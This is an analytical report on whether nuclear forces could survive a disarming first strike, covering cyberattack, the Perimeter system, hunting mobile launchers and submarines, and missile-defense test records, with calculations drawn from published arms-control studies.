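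It is very hard to know in advance whether a cyberattack would work against a nuclear command system. The attacker can't test it in peacetime without showing the other side what to fix. Even a successful intrusion proves only that the attacker got in, and a routine software update could remove that access without the attacker knowing. The attacker also can't build confidence through dozens of full rehearsals, as it could with a missile defense, because the weapon works only once. For these reasons, Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyberattack adds much to the temptation to start a nuclear war, but they think a state that had already decided to strike might well add an untested cyberattack to improve its odds.

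A cyberattack might still provide leverage in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran describe a state that shuts down one important system and threatens to disable others, perhaps as a bluff. This could frighten a government that had lost confidence in its own networks, but it could also lead that government to put its forces on alert or give commanders more freedom to fire.

One way governments have long prepared for the loss of their leaders is pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes others in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders this authority in case an attack cut them off from Washington. Pre-delegation makes decapitation less useful, but it raises the risk that a commander will fire without good reason. Cheng doubts that Xi Jinping would accept it, given how far Xi has centralized power and how many missile-force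 officers he has purged. In the Chinese alert procedure that Kristensen and colleagues describe, base commanders receive authority to launch at a late stage, but only once a formal order arrives. On paper, that makes China's force more exposed to decapitation than one whose commanders can act alone, though China's unwritten arrangements for a war may be different.

The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to published accounts, the leadership switches it on in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions on home territory and contact with the high command is lost, a small crew in a protected bunker can order retaliation by launching rockets that fly overhead and broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles. The missile regiment at Yurya seems to be part of the system. Accounts differ on how much of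 it is automatic. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

Perimeter also gives Russian leaders a reason to wait when a warning is doubtful, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation. An attacker trying to paralyze Russia's command would have to defeat this backup as well as the main system, and might have no way of knowing whether it was on.

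## Searches for mobile launchers in war and in models

Most of the effort in destroying a mobile launcher goes into finding it. Air forces have tried to find and destroy them with conventional weapons in several wars, and analysts have modeled how a nuclear attacker with better sensors might fare.

### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had complete control of the air over Iraq and a new radar aircraft, JSTARS, that could follow moving vehicles. As Glaser and Fetter recount, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties in six weeks against Iraq's roughly 30 mobile launchers for Scud missiles. Iraq still fired 88 Scuds, and the United States could not confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Iraqi crews shortened their launch preparations, stayed off the radio and placed decoy vehicles around the launch areas.

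More recently, Israel hunted Iranian launchers for 12 days in June 2025 and claimed to have destroyed a large share of them, but Iran kept firing until the ceasefire. A longer American and Israeli war against Iran began on February 28, 2026. In early June President Trump said Iran had only 22 percent of its missiles left (Deccan Chronicle, *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%*, 2026). By mid-November the United States estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Ben Ari (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. Iran had just attacked a neighboring country for the second time in 48 hours.

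Iran may have built or dug out some of those missiles after June, so the November estimate does not prove the earlier figure wrong. Both figures count missiles rather than launchers, and destroying launchers can slow the firing while leaving many missiles in storage. The uncertainty is more worrying than either number for anyone planning a disarming strike. After more than eight months of war, officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* found it difficult to track how many missiles Iran had, whether in storage or ready to fire.

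Hunting Russian or Chinese launchers would be harder in most ways. Over Iraq and Iran, aircraft could circle near the launch areas and return the next day. Russia and China have much more territory and stronger air defenses, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside them. A Scud that escaped might wreck a building, so an air force did useful work even if it only kept most crews in hiding. But a state trying to disarm a nuclear power has to destroy every launcher before any of them fires, and can't try again the next day.

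But some differences favor the nuclear attacker. Glaser and Fetter note that the United States had not looked for Scud launch sites before the 1991 war, whereas it has probably studied China's launchers for years. China's DF-31A missile weighs ten times as much as a Scud, and its launcher travels with a conspicuous group of support vehicles. In 1991, American forces often knew roughly where a Scud launcher was, but not precisely enough to hit it with a conventional bomb. A nuclear warhead would have made up for much of that error.

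### How far a launcher can get

How much error a warhead can make up for depends on how long ago someone last saw the launcher. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since that sighting:

> search area = π × (speed × time)²

Doubling the time since a mobile launcher was last seen quadruples the area it could have reached. That time includes any gap since the last satellite pass and the attacking missile's flight of about 30 minutes.

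In their 2017 reply to Green and Long, Glaser and Fetter estimated that all 1,490 missile warheads then in the American force could together destroy launchers across 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometers, depending on how much blast a launcher can withstand. That is about 17 to 40 square kilometers per warhead. The table applies those figures to a launcher moving at 60 kilometers an hour.

| Last sighting before impact | Search area (square km) | Warheads to cover it |
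|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (the warhead can steer toward a late update) | 79 | 2 to 5 |
| 20 minutes (the missile gets updates until it releases its warheads) | 1,300 | 31 to 75 |
| 30 minutes (the launcher is in view when the missile is fired) | 2,800 | 70 to 170 |
| 54 minutes (the sighting is 24 minutes old at firing) | 9,200 | 230 to 550 |
| 90 minutes (the sighting is an hour old at firing) | 25,000 | 630 to 1,520 |

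Eliminating an hour-long gap in satellite coverage cuts the number of warheads needed to destroy one launcher to a ninth, but that is still at least 70. Glaser and Fetter's own example was a launcher built to cross the flat rock of the Gobi Desert at 65 kilometers an hour. They calculated that the whole American missile force would destroy only 8 to 20 of these launchers, even if the attacker could see every one at the moment of firing.

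The first two rows describe weapons that the United States would have to develop. Fetter and Sankaran point out that American nuclear missiles cannot receive information after launch, partly because an enemy might jam the link or divert the warhead. The warheads also cannot steer once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes into the flight.

Roads make the attacker's task much easier. On a single road with no turnoffs, the distance to cover grows in proportion to time, not to its square, and covering 30 kilometers takes only about 4 to 7 warheads. Glaser and Fetter thought the DF-31A's launcher almost certainly had to stay on paved roads, and estimated that attacking one would take a few to a dozen warheads. At 4 to 12 warheads each, attacking China's 132 launchers for the DF-31A family and the DF-41 would take about 530 to 1,580 of the 1,770 deployed American warheads. This assumes the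 attacker has found all 132 and knows which way each is going.

### What radar satellites can see

Ordinary imaging satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30 percent of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic-aperture radar combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path to produce images as detailed as those from a much larger antenna. A moving-target radar detects vehicles by the small change in frequency when its signal bounces off something in motion. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger change, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometers an hour.

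For years the main obstacle was cost. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Its most capable option had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles in a given area 40 to 67 percent of the time. Taking one-meter images of a given area 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion.

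Small radar satellites have changed this, though perhaps less than one would expect from their price. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each scans only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as those in the 2007 study. On those figures, matching one of the large satellites would take about 100 small ones costing $500 million to $1 billion, so the saving is not dramatic. The bigger gain is that a large fleet passes overhead more often and can keep working after losing many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

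### North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press's 2017 model of an American-led hunt for North Korean launchers is the best-known attempt to estimate how well a given number of satellites could search for them. They mapped the country's roads and used terrain software to work out which stretches a radar satellite could see despite the mountains. On an average usable pass, a satellite could see 90 percent of the roads. Each satellite would make about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military and intelligence satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

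Drones would fill gaps in other surveillance. Four Global Hawks circling 80 kilometers outside North Korea's territory could watch 54 percent of the roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country could check suspicious vehicles on 84 percent of the roads if each had five minutes to fly toward one. Together the two groups would cover 97 percent.

This is strong evidence that North Korean crews could not count on driving unseen. But the model measures only how much road is visible, so it doesn't account for launchers hidden in tunnels or shelters. Lieber and Press accept that 24 minutes could be long enough to move between shelters, though the crew would need precise knowledge of satellite orbits and would have little margin for error. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) reports that satellite images of the border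 area show 21 identical drive-through buildings, each about 52 meters long, which might shelter missile or rocket launchers.

The results also do not apply to large countries. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press concede this for Russia and China in a footnote. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and drones flying outside its borders could not see most of it. Stealthy drones would have to survive for hours over defended territory, and if China detected even one, its crews would have time to move their missiles into shelters.

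### Telling a launcher from a truck

A radar that detects moving vehicles mostly detects trucks, so analysts or software must pick out the launchers. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 other large trucks, and image-recognition software flags 99 percent of the launchers but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the trucks. It will flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. A second, independent check of the same quality would clear all but 10 of those trucks, but it would also dismiss about one of the launchers. If the software's errors are independent from one launcher to the next, the first check has only a 37 percent chance of catching all 100.

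Decoys make the sorting much harder. If each launcher comes with ten decoys good enough to pass both checks, the attacker has 1,000 false targets again. The enemy could also make its launchers look ordinary, which may be cheaper than making decoys look real. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked in the 1980s on a mobile ICBM and launcher that looked just like a common semi-truck from the outside. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an attacker could not have picked it out from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet highways.

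Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argued that AI could not solve the problem of finding mobile launchers. There are few pictures of real launchers to train on, so software tends to miss them, and adding artificial examples makes it mistake more trucks for launchers. AI has since moved well past many of the limits they described. Their point that an enemy can deceive the software holds up better, because the enemy can change a launcher's appearance or save its best deceptions for a war. At workshops described in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018), a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, expected states to be able to fool the AI.

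A more capable AI could follow every vehicle that leaves a missile base, rather than rely on appearance. It could also combine radar, optical images and radio signals, so that a disguise that fools one sensor might fail against another. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence*, published in June 2026, argues that combining radar and optical satellites threatens the survival of mobile missiles. It also notes that such systems depend heavily on data networks and satellite links, which an enemy could attack. A tunnel with several exits is a simpler countermeasure, because the AI has to start tracking again when the vehicles come out.

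### Cold War tracking and the argument over China

The United States has been trying to find mobile launchers for decades. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the article by Long and Green that restarted the debate, argues that American intelligence had important and underappreciated success against Soviet mobile missiles as well as submarines. Much of the effort went into intercepting radio signals. Geist and Lohn report that in the late 1980s a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into target plans for B-2 bombers.

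This history is good evidence that mobile missiles can be found. But locating all of the launchers at once is much harder than locating some of them some of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of knowing where all of 100 launchers are, an attacker would need to locate each one about 99.95 percent of the time, if its failures were independent.

Glaser and Fetter argued in 2016 that China could keep well short of that point by using decoys, tunnels, mountains that block radar, and weapons that jam or destroy satellites. Green and Long replied that this argument left out how an attacker could respond to these measures. Mountain valleys have few roads, often steep ones, so a launcher hiding there has fewer places to go. An attacker that finds tunnel entrances can bomb them. Jamming reveals which area is being protected. Sensors that record many wavelengths might distinguish decoys from real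 launchers, and stealthy drones and sensors hidden on the ground could follow vehicles that satellites miss.

Their best point is that a launcher crew has to arrange fuel, rest stops and movements with its support vehicles, perhaps for weeks, and will probably report to headquarters at least sometimes. An enemy might intercept radio calls or tap commercial landlines, and military landlines tie the crew to certain places. An attacker that can choose when to strike can take advantage of any lapse.

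Glaser and Fetter agreed that the contest would continue after the countermeasures they proposed, and that swarms of small satellites would make hiding harder. They expected China to be able to keep up, partly because many of its countermeasures are cheap. It could build hundreds of jammers for every missile and put an identical jammer on the missile's vehicle, so the attacker would face tens of thousands of possible targets. Noisemakers could fool ground sensors, as the Viet Cong did by playing recordings of truck traffic. Green and Long had doubted that crews could fire from unfamiliar places without satellite navigation. Glaser and Fetter answered that China could survey thousands of sites in advance, and that a missile aimed at a city does not need great accuracy.

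Much of the evidence that would settle this question is classified. The exchange shows that mobile missiles are only as safe as their crews and engineers make them, and that a lazy or overconfident force could be highly vulnerable, but not that an attacker could find every launcher of a competent force. In 2024 Fetter and Sankaran judged that a capable adversary should be able to use camouflage, concealment and deception to defeat persistent tracking, but they were unsure whether governments would trust those measures without also building more weapons.

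### In the garrison and in the field

All of this concerns launchers that have left their bases. Launchers in garrison are at known locations, so attacking them is much like attacking silos, but easier. In Lieber and Press's model, two 1985 Minuteman warheads aimed at each of 100 hardened launcher shelters would have left about 8 intact. The improved 2017 attack they modeled would have left none on average, as with silos. At two warheads per shelter, targeting all 132 of China's launchers in garrison would take at most 264 warheads, and far fewer if several launchers shared a shelter.

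Russia routinely keeps some of its mobile missiles in the field, so even a complete surprise attack would miss part of the force. Late in the Cold War, Soviet officials considered halving the share on patrol because they worried about sabotage and accidents. Chinese launchers normally leave their garrisons only for occasional training. North Korea's peacetime routine is less certain, and Lieber and Press assumed that its launchers stay in hardened shelters until a conflict begins.

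For China, the timing of dispersal could matter more than the quality of an attacker's satellites. China has to bring warheads out of storage before its launchers can hide, and Glaser and Fetter think an attacker could cut the roads, bridges and rail tunnels that the warhead convoys need. Moving early in a crisis may signal that China expects a nuclear war, but waiting may let a strike catch most of its mobile missiles in places that the United States has had years to map.

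## Tracking missile submarines: the Cold War record and the physics of detection

Most people who think retaliation is secure rely mainly on missile submarines, because a submarine at sea has a stretch of ocean to hide in, while a mobile land-based launcher can hide only where it can drive. They have some reason to worry, because the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines for years during the Cold War.

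### How the US Navy followed Soviet boats

In the 1950s the U.S. Navy began laying lines of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed and cabling them to listening stations ashore. The Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, relied on the long distances that low-frequency sound travels in deep water, where differences in temperature and pressure keep bending it back toward a middle layer, away from the surface and the bottom. The pumps, turbines and propellers of early nuclear submarines hummed at a few steady frequencies that listeners could pick out even when faint. In 1961, arrays off the American East Coast followed one of the Navy's own missile submarines, the USS *George Washington*, all the way to Britain. A year later, an array near Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland and the United Kingdom.

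Soviet missile submarines had to come within reach of these arrays because their first missiles had short ranges. *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013) quotes Russian authors on how long the boats spent in transit from their bases. SOSUS gave a rough position, and patrol aircraft narrowed it down by dropping floating hydrophones. An attack submarine, built to hunt ships and other submarines, could then move in behind the Soviet boat, which could hear almost nothing there over its own noise, and follow it for days or even the whole patrol. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed a Yankee-class missile submarine in this way, according to the Submarine Force Museum.

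Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." The count included boats in port. In the 1980s the Soviet Union kept 80 to 90 percent of its roughly 65 missile submarines in port in peacetime, so tracking every boat at sea meant following about 7 to 13. Jeremiah thought the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at short notice, which is a weaker claim than that it could destroy all of it.

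*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* uses this record to argue that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. In *Article Review 41*, the political scientist Ross (2015) found the history carefully researched but noted that it often relies on words such as "likely" and "could have", which are hard to avoid when the patrol records are secret. American tracking also had some clear failures. In October 1962, five Soviet submarines sailed from the Kola Peninsula, and American forces did not detect them until they reached the Caribbean.

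### How the Soviet Union recovered

In 1973 the Soviet Navy began to deploy Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could eventually fly nearly 5,000 miles. The submarines could strike American cities from the Barents Sea without crossing a SOSUS barrier. Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could also guard them in these home waters, which navies call bastions. Some went under the Arctic ice. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* explains that noise from moving ice and marine life interferes with sonar there, and that the ice makes communication very difficult and confuses homing torpedoes.

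The US Navy had expected quieter Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, but for years each new class was louder than it had feared. Then the Victor III attack submarine, which entered service in 1978, proved quieter than the Navy had estimated. By the mid-1980s the Akula class was about as quiet as many American boats, and keeping contact with one could require ships, aircraft, submarines and seabed arrays working together. Soviet missile submarines remained noisier than the Akula, so their longer-range missiles and their bastions probably protected them more than quieting did.

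The Soviets also learned how exposed their submarines were from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold them secrets, and they rewrote their naval war plans. American intelligence later learned of the changes, and a senior official told historians, in an account reproduced by the Submarine Force Museum, that there would be "more holes in our submarines than we originally thought". The Soviets had public warnings too. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst reading American statements since 1970 would infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets.

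The US Navy prepared to follow Soviet missile submarines into their bastions, and at least three times in the 1980s it sent its whole attack submarine force to sea within days. The Soviets kept many of their best attack submarines at home to meet this threat. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article called the bastion strategy a tribute to American submarine hunting.

A nuclear power's submarines can therefore be vulnerable for a decade or more without its leaders knowing how bad the problem is. But once the Soviets acted, they removed much of the American advantage in about ten years by using longer-range missiles, better machinery and waters they already controlled. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large lead in quietness over Russia or China. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

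### What ten decibels do to a sonar

A passive sonar only listens. Whether it detects a submarine depends on four quantities, which engineers measure in decibels so that they can add and subtract them. Ten decibels is a factor of ten in sound power, and twenty is a factor of a hundred.

> signal above noise = source noise − transmission loss − background noise + array gain

Source noise is the sound the submarine makes, measured close to it. Transmission loss is how much that sound fades on its way to the hydrophones. Background noise comes from waves, ships and animals. Array gain is the improvement in detection from combining many hydrophones. The submarine's sound adds up across them, while random noise partly cancels.

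Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that a submarine makes 130 decibels of noise, the background noise is 65 decibels, and an array of 100 hydrophones provides 20 decibels of gain. If the operator needs a signal 5 decibels above the noise to be confident of a detection, the sound can lose up to 80 decibels on the way to the array. Sound that spreads equally in all directions loses 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, so it has lost 60 decibels at 1 kilometer and 80 at 10. The sonar can therefore detect this submarine out to 10 kilometers.

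If the submarine is 10 decibels quieter, its sound can lose only 70 decibels before it becomes undetectable, and the detection range drops to 3.2 kilometers. The area in which the submarine can be detected shrinks from about 314 square kilometers to 31. In shallow water that traps sound between the surface and the bottom, the same 10 decibels can reduce the range even more, in theory by a factor of up to ten.

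The first Chinese Type 094 boats are an estimated hundred times as loud as the stealthiest Russian and American ones. That is a gap of 20 decibels, so in this simple model a hunter could hear the Chinese boats ten times as far away. Newer boats are probably harder to hear. Stefanick cites a retired American naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and would have to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

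The distance at which a submarine can be heard can depend as much on the sea as on the submarine. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which could change the detection range tenfold if all else stayed equal. In 2021, four Chinese researchers, Wang, Kong, Cheng and Chen, calculated the ranges at which American systems could detect a submarine near the Miyako Strait, an exit from the East China Sea. Stefanick reports their estimates for a SOSUS array as 5 to 63 kilometers for a slow submarine and 50 to 90 for a fast one. A sonar towed by a ship could detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometers. The strait is about 250 kilometers wide, so closing it to slow submarines would take two seabed arrays at the longest estimated range and 25 at the shortest.

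Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. But because the pulse has to travel out and back, the submarine can usually hear it from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. That gives the submarine time to turn away.

### How long a search takes

A search is easiest to calculate if the hunter knows nothing about where the submarine is. Stefanick imagines five Russian or Chinese missile submarines spread over 3 million square kilometers of home waters. Ten American attack submarines look for them, each moving at 10 kilometers an hour and hearing everything within 10 kilometers. Two hunters search each missile submarine's patrol area of 600,000 square kilometers, and they already know its boundaries.

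Together the two sweep 400 square kilometers an hour, so they cover the area once in about 63 days. That would be enough if the missile submarine stayed still. Since it moves, it can wander into water the hunters have already searched, and the chance of finding it follows a curve that never quite reaches 100 percent:

> chance of finding the boat = 1 − e^(−days searched ÷ 63)

Reaching a 95 percent chance of finding a given boat takes about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180, and raising it to 95 percent would take more than nine months. If the boats were 10 decibels quieter, as in the sonar example, reaching 95 percent for just one boat would take more than a year and a half.

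Stefanick's example favors the hunters because it leaves out false alarms, decoys and any threat to the attack submarines. In a real bastion, the defender can use noisy active sonar freely and has shore stations, aircraft and minefields nearby. Russia has been installing seabed sonar in the Arctic and developing an underwater drone called Surrogat, which can imitate a submarine over a range of 1,400 kilometers. If the defender's sensors take an average of 30 days to find a hunter, and the hunters take an average of 63 days to find the missile submarine, the defender will find a hunter first about two times in three.

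In a long conventional war, the United States might sink some boats one by one, which would reduce the number of warheads that could later hit American cities. But the other side would see its deterrent disappearing with each loss and might use the rest. For a disarming first strike, the attacker must know where the boats are before the war begins, so trailing them from port is much more promising than searching for them. But defenders can send their own ships and submarines to check for followers behind each departing boat.

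### Signals other than sound

A missile submarine is about 170 meters long and made of steel, and it disturbs the ocean in several ways besides making noise. The detection ranges below come mostly from Stefanick's review.

| Signal | Plausible range | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion of Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | Fades with the cube of distance |
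| Electric field | Tens of meters | Natural electrical noise |
| Wake seen by radar | From aircraft or orbit if the boat is fast and shallow; none shown for a slow, deep boat | Wind, waves and ship wakes |
| Laser light reflected from the hull | From above, into the upper ocean only | Clouds, and light lost in the water |
| Heat and salt mixed by the wake | In the wake or close to it | Very weak at the surface if the boat is slow and deep |

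Extending a magnetic sensor's range from 1 kilometer to 6 requires improving its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. A more sensitive sensor would also pick up more natural variation, and an enemy could fool it with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic field.

Radar satellites get the most attention because radar works through clouds and covers large areas. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves that can reach the surface and change its texture. American and Soviet scientists have studied this effect since the 1970s. In simulations by the Chinese researchers Liu and Jin, published in 2017, radar could identify a wake under the right conditions, but the chance fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep.

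Power and weather both limit the use of satellite lasers to find submarines. A satellite in low orbit covers about 7 kilometers a second, so to hit a hull 10 meters wide with three pulses as it passes, its laser must fire about 2,000 times a second. At one joule a pulse, roughly the minimum in one published model, that requires a 2-kilowatt beam, which would sample only a single line of water below the satellite. Clouds block the beam, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and almost 80 percent of the time.

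### Whether the oceans could become transparent

Chinese scientists planning a satellite mission called Guanlan were writing about ocean science when they described it as a step toward a "transparent ocean". The phrase caused some alarm, but it referred only to water down to the thermocline, the layer where temperature starts to drop quickly. A more serious possibility is that a combination of new technologies, rather than any one sensor, could allow persistent tracking of submarines. Fetter and Sankaran think it could, though they add that the same technologies may help submarines survive. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could speed up the research and engineering behind such a system, and that only a handful of submarines would be at sea in a surprise peacetime attack.

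Sheer numbers of sensors could make up for short range. The minimum number is the patrol area divided by the circle each sensor can hear:

> sensors = area ÷ (π × range²)

| Range of each sensor | Home waters, 3 million square km | Open ocean, 10 million square km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km (magnetic) | 950,000 | 3.2 million |
| 3.2 km (the quieter boat) | 95,000 | 320,000 |
| 10 km (the louder boat) | 9,500 | 32,000 |
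| 60 km (a seabed array on a good day) | 270 | 880 |

Circular detection areas must overlap to leave no gaps, so complete coverage takes at least a fifth more sensors. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometers to patrol, so the last column understates the attacker's task. Still, 32,000 sensors is not an absurd number for a very rich state, especially if AI made drones cheap to mass-produce, so the number alone does not rule out the project.

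Operating the sensors is harder than building them. A study from China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large underwater drone with an advanced hydrogen power supply could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour before running out of energy, which is about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay out for months, so drones would have to follow it in relays, handing over wherever it was. Stefanick assumes they could signal each other over 10 kilometers, which takes a transmitter so loud that the submarine might hear it. At that spacing, covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or repair. Small nuclear reactors would solve the endurance problem, but Stefanick expects quiet ones to make each drone almost as expensive as an attack submarine.

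The number of false alarms grows with the number of sensors. If 32,000 sensors each make one decision a minute and wrongly report a submarine once in 100,000 decisions, they produce about 460 false contacts a day while searching for perhaps five submarines. Software can discard most of these by checking whether successive contacts fit the path of a single moving object. But above a certain density of false alarms, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power, because random contacts form tracks that look real.

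Statistics sets the main limit on what AI can do with sound. For any given recording and type of noise, there is a point past which no algorithm can miss fewer submarines without raising more false alarms. Recovering the 10 decibels lost to quieting takes about ten times as many hydrophones, or between 10 and 100 times as much listening time. Adding hydrophones or listening longer eventually stops helping, because the submarine moves and the ocean scrambles the sound.

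AI can bring a real system closer to the limit, and nobody outside the navies knows how far from it current systems are. The best neural-network detectors in Stefanick's review combined learning from data with models of ocean physics. They beat older methods at some tasks, but they still performed worse as the signal weakened relative to the noise, and there was little evidence on how well they would work in unfamiliar waters. Stefanick finished the paper in January 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. A stronger system might combine raw data from thousands of sensors before testing for a submarine, which can reveal boats too faint for any single sensor to detect. This requires sending far more data through water, which carries it poorly. Cables solve that problem, but they are much easier to lay and protect near one's own coast than near an enemy's.

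Stefanick expects AI to help the defender at least as much as it helps an intruder hunting its submarines. A navy can record its own waters continuously and knows which contacts were real, so it has better training data. AI can also produce fake submarine sounds, although playing a recording of a real boat through an underwater loudspeaker may already be good enough. The argument is convincing for bastions but weaker for the open ocean, where a missile submarine usually works alone and its safety depends on the area being too large to watch.

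### Holding every boat at once

Even perfect detection gives a submarine's position only at one moment. To disarm an enemy, an attacker must keep track of every boat at sea, get an order to forces near each one, and destroy them all before any can fire. It must also strike the silos and launchers at about the same time. Missing a single boat can leave the enemy with dozens of warheads.

Suppose an attacker can track each submarine 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would track all of five boats at once 59 percent of the time, and all of ten 35 percent of the time. An attacker that can choose when to strike does not need to track every boat all the time. Even if it tracked each of five boats only half the time, it would be tracking all five at once for a total of about 11 days a year.

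But it would have to know when those days were. If each of the five contacts has a 5 percent chance of being a decoy or a false track, the chance that all five are real is only 77 percent. The target would also have time to react, because a torpedo running at 60 knots takes ten minutes to cover 10 nautical miles and can be heard almost from launch. Firing from closer leaves less time to react but makes it more likely that the submarine will notice it is being followed. Nuclear depth charges would allow for a larger error in position, but the attacker would still need to deliver them against all the submarines at once.

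A navy's exposure therefore depends heavily on how many boats it has at sea. When a whole fleet is in port, as China's was in March 2026, an attacker does not have to search for any submarines. Britain normally has one boat on patrol, and an enemy could concentrate all its hunters on that boat, starting from a known base. If an attacker could track any one boat 90 percent of the time, a defender that sent out a second would cut the attacker's chance of tracking both to 81 percent.

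The United States keeps several boats at sea in a much larger area. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable now and probably for at least the next 20 years, partly because an ocean-wide tracking network would be visible long before it worked. That is a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but the Soviet Navy underestimated for years how well the Americans could hear its boats.

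## Missile defense in flight tests and in combat

If a submarine, launcher or silo survives a first strike, the attacker's last chance to limit damage is to shoot down the missiles launched from it. The United States has tested a defense against long-range missiles since 1999. Since 2024, Israel, the United States and their partners have defended against several large Iranian missile attacks. These attacks provide much more data than the tests, but the missiles were much easier to intercept than long-range ones.

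### Twenty tests of the homeland defense

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs. Its 44 interceptors sit in silos, 40 in Alaska and 4 in California. Each carries a kill vehicle about 1.4 meters long, which finds its target with an infrared sensor, steers with small thrusters and destroys the warhead by ramming it.

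The American Physical Society's count of 11 hits in 20 tests is lower than some others. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) listed 12 hits in 19 attempts, and American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) called a December 2023 test the 13th intercept. Two tests seem to explain the difference. In a 2006 test, the kill vehicle struck only a "glancing blow". Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021) reports that the agency scored this as a hit, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, scored it as no kill. The agency also lists eight failures, which makes 20 results from 19 attempts, apparently because it counted both interceptors in a 2019 test that fired two at one target.

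All eight of those failures were ordinary mechanical or guidance faults. Three times the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, and twice the interceptor failed to launch. The other three involved a cooling fault, a guidance error, and poor performance by the kill vehicle and a radar. Engineers can fix faults like these, and the last four tests, from 2014 to 2023, all succeeded, although four straight hits are statistically consistent with a true hit rate just under half. The Army's THAAD system, which defends small areas against shorter-range missiles, has hit its target in all 16 tests, so ramming a missile in flight can be very reliable.

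The homeland tests have rarely made it hard for the kill vehicle to tell the warhead from decoys. The five successful tests between 1999 and 2002 all used a large balloon that was brighter than the mock warhead, and some also used small balloons that were dimmer. Engineers programmed the interceptor in advance with the difference to look for. Of the next three tests that the agency scored as hits, two carried no decoys and the third failed to release them. Later tests used balloons and a spent rocket stage.

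The agency disputes that its tests are unrealistic. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that after the first success against an ICBM-class target, in 2017, the agency's director said the target had included decoys and the test had replicated a real threat. But the American Physical Society found that, as of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures, meaning decoys and warhead motions designed to deceive the defense. Testers also timed every successful test so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background, and the only night test failed for a reason unrelated to the lighting.

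Only the 2017 and 2019 GMD tests used ICBM-range targets. The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* describes the December 2023 target as an intermediate-range missile. By comparison, the Navy test-fires its Trident submarine missile about five times a year. GMD tests are expensive, and the Missile Defense Agency also has a reason to avoid tests it might fail, because it hopes successful ones will discourage other countries from building missiles.

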